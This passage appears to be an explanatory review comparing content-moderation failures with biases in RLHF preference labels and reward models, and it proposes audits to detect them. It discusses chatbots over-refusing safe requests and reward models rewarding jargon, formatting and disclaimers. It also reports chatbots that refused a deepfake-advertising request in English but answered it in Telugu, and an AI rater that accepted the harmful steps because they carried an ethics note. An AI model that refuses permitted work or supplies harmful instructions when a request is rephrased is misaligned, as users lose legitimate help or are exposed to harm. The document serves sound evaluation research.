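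On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote for the better of two answers, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points, even though an estimated 18 percent of the labelers preferred paragraphs. Length had a much weaker effect in the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, where winning answers averaged 956 characters and losing ones 940.

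New labels can reduce these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the losing answer had extra jargon, vagueness or another unwanted feature. The reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by about 4 points for flattery and 5 for lists, which the models had not favored more than people did before the new training. A company should therefore measure what people want before it trains a reward model against a feature.

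### Refusals

Platforms remove some posts that their rules allow, as users' successful appeals show. The counterpart in reward data would be labels that favor refusing safe requests. The early OpenAI run in which badly balanced safety labels led to over-refusal is some evidence of this.

The labels that Anthropic collected in 2022 also favor some refusals. Movva and colleagues found that engaging with a violent or illegal request, rather than refusing, lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model before and after training on these labels and found that the model rewarded refusals more after training. But refusing to help with violence is usually correct, so neither result demonstrates over-refusal. In the same labels, deflecting the question or expressing uncertainty also lowered an answer's chance of winning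 by 14 points.

Public voters, by contrast, favor answers over refusals. Movva and colleagues found that refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning on Chatbot Arena by 31 points, the largest effect they found there. In the examples they read, most of the refusals were justified, and the winning answer often contained unsafe material. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied refusals in nearly 50,000 comparisons from the same site. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, reports Pasch's finding that refusing on ethical grounds cut an answer's win rate from 36 percent to 8 percent.

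People may penalize refusals without considering whether they were justified. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants rated how ethically appropriate a chatbot's answers were. The way the chatbot responded, for example by refusing or complying, explained about 22 percent of the variation in ratings, while the user's intent explained 0.04 percent.

Chatbots answer with some randomness, so the same model may refuse one user and help another who asks nearly the same thing. Kireyev compared how often the refused users and the helped users sent another message. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset that he could measure precisely, refused users were less likely to send one, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. These users weren't labeling anything, but a company that treated continued use as a sign of a good answer would learn to refuse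 less.

Chatbot Arena's visitors aren't typical labelers, since they choose their own prompts and no company gives them a safety guideline. Their votes still matter because developers train models on them. When Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on this data, it picked the safe answer on only 8.9 percent of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The labels made the model too permissive, which is the opposite of moderation's failure.

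A company that replaced public votes with AI ratings could move from too few refusals back to too many. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that AI raters judged ethical refusals significantly more favorably than human users did, but found no such difference for technical refusals, such as a chatbot explaining that it has no live data.

An average over all refusals can't show which of these problems a company has. *Preference learning in shades of gray* reports that refusing made little difference to which answer won in its data, but labelers who rewarded good refusals and penalized bad ones would produce the same average. A better test would use 300 safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. Labelers would compare a refusal with a correct answer for each one, and nearly every label that favored the refusal would be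 a mistake.

### Languages

Facebook's moderation was weaker in places its policy staff knew less well, as the errors in its files on Myanmar and the Balkans showed. Meta's employees say its AI systems also do worse in languages other than English.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a test in which chatbots were asked how to run an advertising campaign with a deepfake of a brand's spokesperson, without permission. Two chatbots refused when the request was in English but answered when it was in Telugu, a language of southern India. One of the Telugu answers listed the steps and added a short section on ethics. An AI rater accepted that answer because it discussed ethics.

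One case can't show how often this happens, and this one is only partly about language. The chatbots refused the prompt in one language but not in Telugu, which is a real gap. They answered the Telugu prompt in English, though, so the AI rater's mistake may have had little to do with Telugu. It accepted harmful instructions because of a surface cue, the disclaimer that came with them. The same evaluation found that the rater seemed to understand the answers in most cases.

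To separate the two problems, a company could have translators put the same pairs into Telugu and compare the raters' accuracy in each language. If a rater accepts the disclaimer in both languages, the company should fix the guideline. If the rater makes the mistake only in Telugu, the company needs a better rater for that language.

### Fatigue and distressing material

Moderators often see violence and abuse for hours at a time, and researchers and journalists have documented the psychological strain. Some labelers read similar material, such as prompts about suicide or abuse. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that this strain could change which answers labelers prefer.

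Their paper offers a hypothesis and an audit plan, but no data on labelers. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from moderation and safety labeling, and that much less is known about people who compare answers. They suggest two ways strain could reach preference labels. A worker might move from moderation to preference labeling at the same vendor and still feel the effects, or the preference-labeling prompts might themselves be distressing.

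They expect strained labelers to favor answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. Suppose strain affects 20 percent of labels and makes a labeler 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The share of all labels favoring comforting answers then rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, say from 50 to 53 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 53 percent share gives comforting answers a reward lead of about 0.12. More labels won't remove that lead if the strain always pushes choices in the same direction.

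The direction is a guess, though, because a tired labeler might equally choose the shorter answer or the first one on the screen. The proposed pilot study can't settle this, because it would examine the answers of three versions of one chatbot, Tulu 3 8B. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that even a positive result would not show that labelers' condition caused it. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency between a person's ratings. Working conditions could still matter, but this finding isn't evidence that they do.

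A company could test the idea directly by giving labelers the same ordinary pairs at randomly chosen times, some after a batch of distressing prompts and some after a batch of recipes. It would need about 2,200 labels in each group for a shift of 3 percentage points to lie two standard errors from zero. Whatever the result, the company should limit workers' exposure to distressing material, because it harms them whether or not it changes their labels.

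### Where a reward model's bias comes from

A biased reward model may have learned from a bad guideline, from labelers' own prejudices or from an odd selection of answers. It may also have had the bias before it saw any labels, because developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already read a great deal of text. To separate these causes, a company has to change one of them and keep the others the same:

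| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | The instructions | The pairs, with labelers assigned at random |
| Labelers | The group of people who judge | The pairs and the guideline |
| Sampled answers | How the company produces the answers | The prompts, labelers and guideline |
| Base model | Whether the model has trained on the labels | The pairs it scores |

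*SEAL* illustrates the last comparison. Revel and colleagues used two versions of a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, one trained on three datasets and the other on those three plus Anthropic's 160,800 pairs from 2022. They measured how much each version rewarded particular features. Harmlessness lowered the reward by 0.85 points in the first version and raised it by 2.09 in the second, so the added labels probably caused the model to reward harmlessness. Eloquence raised the reward by 1.40 points in the first version and by only 0.81 in the second. The reward for eloquence therefore came from the earlier training, and the new labels reduced it.

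The same comparison shows where the reward model didn't follow its labels:

| Before training on the labels | After | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the label | Matched | 48% | 86% |
| Conflicted | Matched | 26% | 74% |
| Conflicted | Conflicted | 18% | 34% |
| Matched | Conflicted | 8% | 47% |

After training, the reward model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26 percent of pairs. Ordinary noise in the labels could explain nearly all of this, though Revel and colleagues call it "alignment resistance", which suggests a fault in the model. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on about 63 percent of comparisons. Two people would agree that often if each made the usual choice 75.5 percent of the time. A perfect reward model that always made the usual choice would then conflict with 24.5 percent of the labels.

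The last column supports this explanation. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness for 73 percent of the pairs, which suggests that many were close. Where the ratings did show a difference, they usually agreed with the reward model on the pairs that never matched. Some of those labels are probably wrong. The two models could also share a bias from training on similar text, but Revel and colleagues couldn't check this without the models' original training data.

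Movva and colleagues ran an even more direct test by changing the labels themselves. They reversed up to 1,000 labels on the Chatbot Arena pairs in which voters had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, and each time trained a new reward model from the same base model. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, with no clear loss on other subjects. Since only the labels had changed, they must have caused much of the original problem.

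An apparent bias in preference data can come from the answers sampled for comparison, a cause that is easy to overlook. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75 percent of the labelers placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that the topic was usually irrelevant to the question. The labelers were right to reject those answers. But a reward model trained on their choices might also give lower scores to answers that mention sustainability when a user asks about it, because the data contain few answers where it is relevant.

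### An audit with 400 pairs

A company can check its labels for dialect bias with a fairly small audit. It asks people who speak both mainstream and African American English to write 400 answers, each in both dialects, and has other speakers confirm that the two versions mean the same thing. Half of the prompts are in one dialect and half in the other. The company shuffles the order of the answers and mixes the pairs into ordinary work, because labelers who recognize a test may hide their usual preference.

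If dialect makes no difference, labelers should choose each version about 200 times. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the count, is

√(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10.

Suppose they choose mainstream English 240 times and African American English 160 times. That is four standard errors from an even split, and chance alone would produce a result at least that uneven in fewer than 1 in 10,000 audits. The true rate of preference for mainstream English is probably between 55 and 65 percent.

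This calculation assumes 400 independent choices. If ten labelers judge 40 pairs each, one person with a strong preference can affect many of the results. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction for this, 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *n* is the number of choices per labeler and *ρ* measures how similar each labeler's choices are. With *n* = 40 and *ρ* = 0.05, the correction is 2.95. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of that, rising from 10 to about 17, so 240 is only 2.3 standard errors from an even split. The company should spread the pairs over as many labelers as it can.

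It should also check the prompts in African American English separately. If labelers just matched the user's dialect, they would choose mainstream English for mainstream prompts and African American English for the rest, and the total would be close to 200. A preference for mainstream English in both halves is better evidence of bias.

The audit has now found a bias in the labels, but not its cause. The company next gives the same pairs to a second group of labelers, drawn at random from the same pool, and adds a sentence to the guideline: "Dialect doesn't affect the quality of an answer." It also has the reward model score the pairs before and after training on the company's ordinary labels. For the reward model, it records the average gap between the scores instead of counting wins, since even a tiny gap can produce a win every time. Invented results might look like this:

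| Who judged the pairs | Choices for mainstream English | Lead in reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers with the current guideline | 240 of 400 | 0.41 |
| Labelers with the added sentence | 205 of 400 | 0.05 |
| Reward model before training on the labels | | 0.03 |
| Reward model after training on the labels | | 0.44 |

For the labelers, the last column shows the lead that a reward model would learn from their choices. The reward model had almost no bias before training and about as much as the labelers afterwards, so the bias didn't come from the base model. The added sentence removed most of the labelers' preference, a difference of 35 choices, or about 2.5 standard errors. The company should add the sentence to its guideline, relabel the affected pairs and run the audit again.

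Other results would have led to other remedies. If the lead had been 0.4 both before and after training, new instructions for labelers would not have been enough, and the company would have needed extra training pairs like those Bharadwaj and colleagues used. If labelers had split evenly but the lead had still grown during training, the company should have looked at the sampled answers, because African American English might have appeared mostly in jokes or careless replies, which labelers had good reason to reject. If the added sentence had made no difference, the company could have given the pairs to labelers who speak the dialect.

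### How strong the evidence is

The table also covers failures that arise earlier in the process: gaps in the rules, time pressure and outdated instructions. "Shown" means researchers have found the failure in reward data or in models trained on it, even if they haven't settled the cause.

| Failure in moderation | Counterpart in reward data | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against a dialect | Lower accuracy and scores for African American English | Partly shown | All 17 reward models did worse on translated text, but results on human-written text were mixed |
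| Reliance on surface cues | Preference for jargon, vagueness and formatting | Shown | Reward models conflicted with people on jargon and vagueness more than half the time |
| Over-removal by people | Human labels that favor needless refusals | Contradicted for public voters | Voters penalized even justified refusals |
| Over-removal by software | AI raters that favor needless refusals | Partly shown | AI raters liked ethical refusals more than users did, but some of those refusals may have been justified |
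| Uneven quality across languages | Worse judgments outside English | Partly shown | An AI rater accepted a harmful answer to a Telugu prompt, possibly because of its disclaimer |
| Fatigue and distressing material | Labels that change with the labeler's condition | Untested | Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit and report no data |
| Gaps in the rules | Arbitrary choices that the reward model learns | Partly shown | Reward models went against the principles almost as often as labelers did |
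| Time pressure | Rushed labels that favor answers that look thorough | Untested | Raters described the pressure, but their accounts don't measure its effect on labels |
| Outdated instructions | Old labels that teach an abandoned rule | Shown | With outdated data, OpenAI's chatbot never refused in the style its current policy required |
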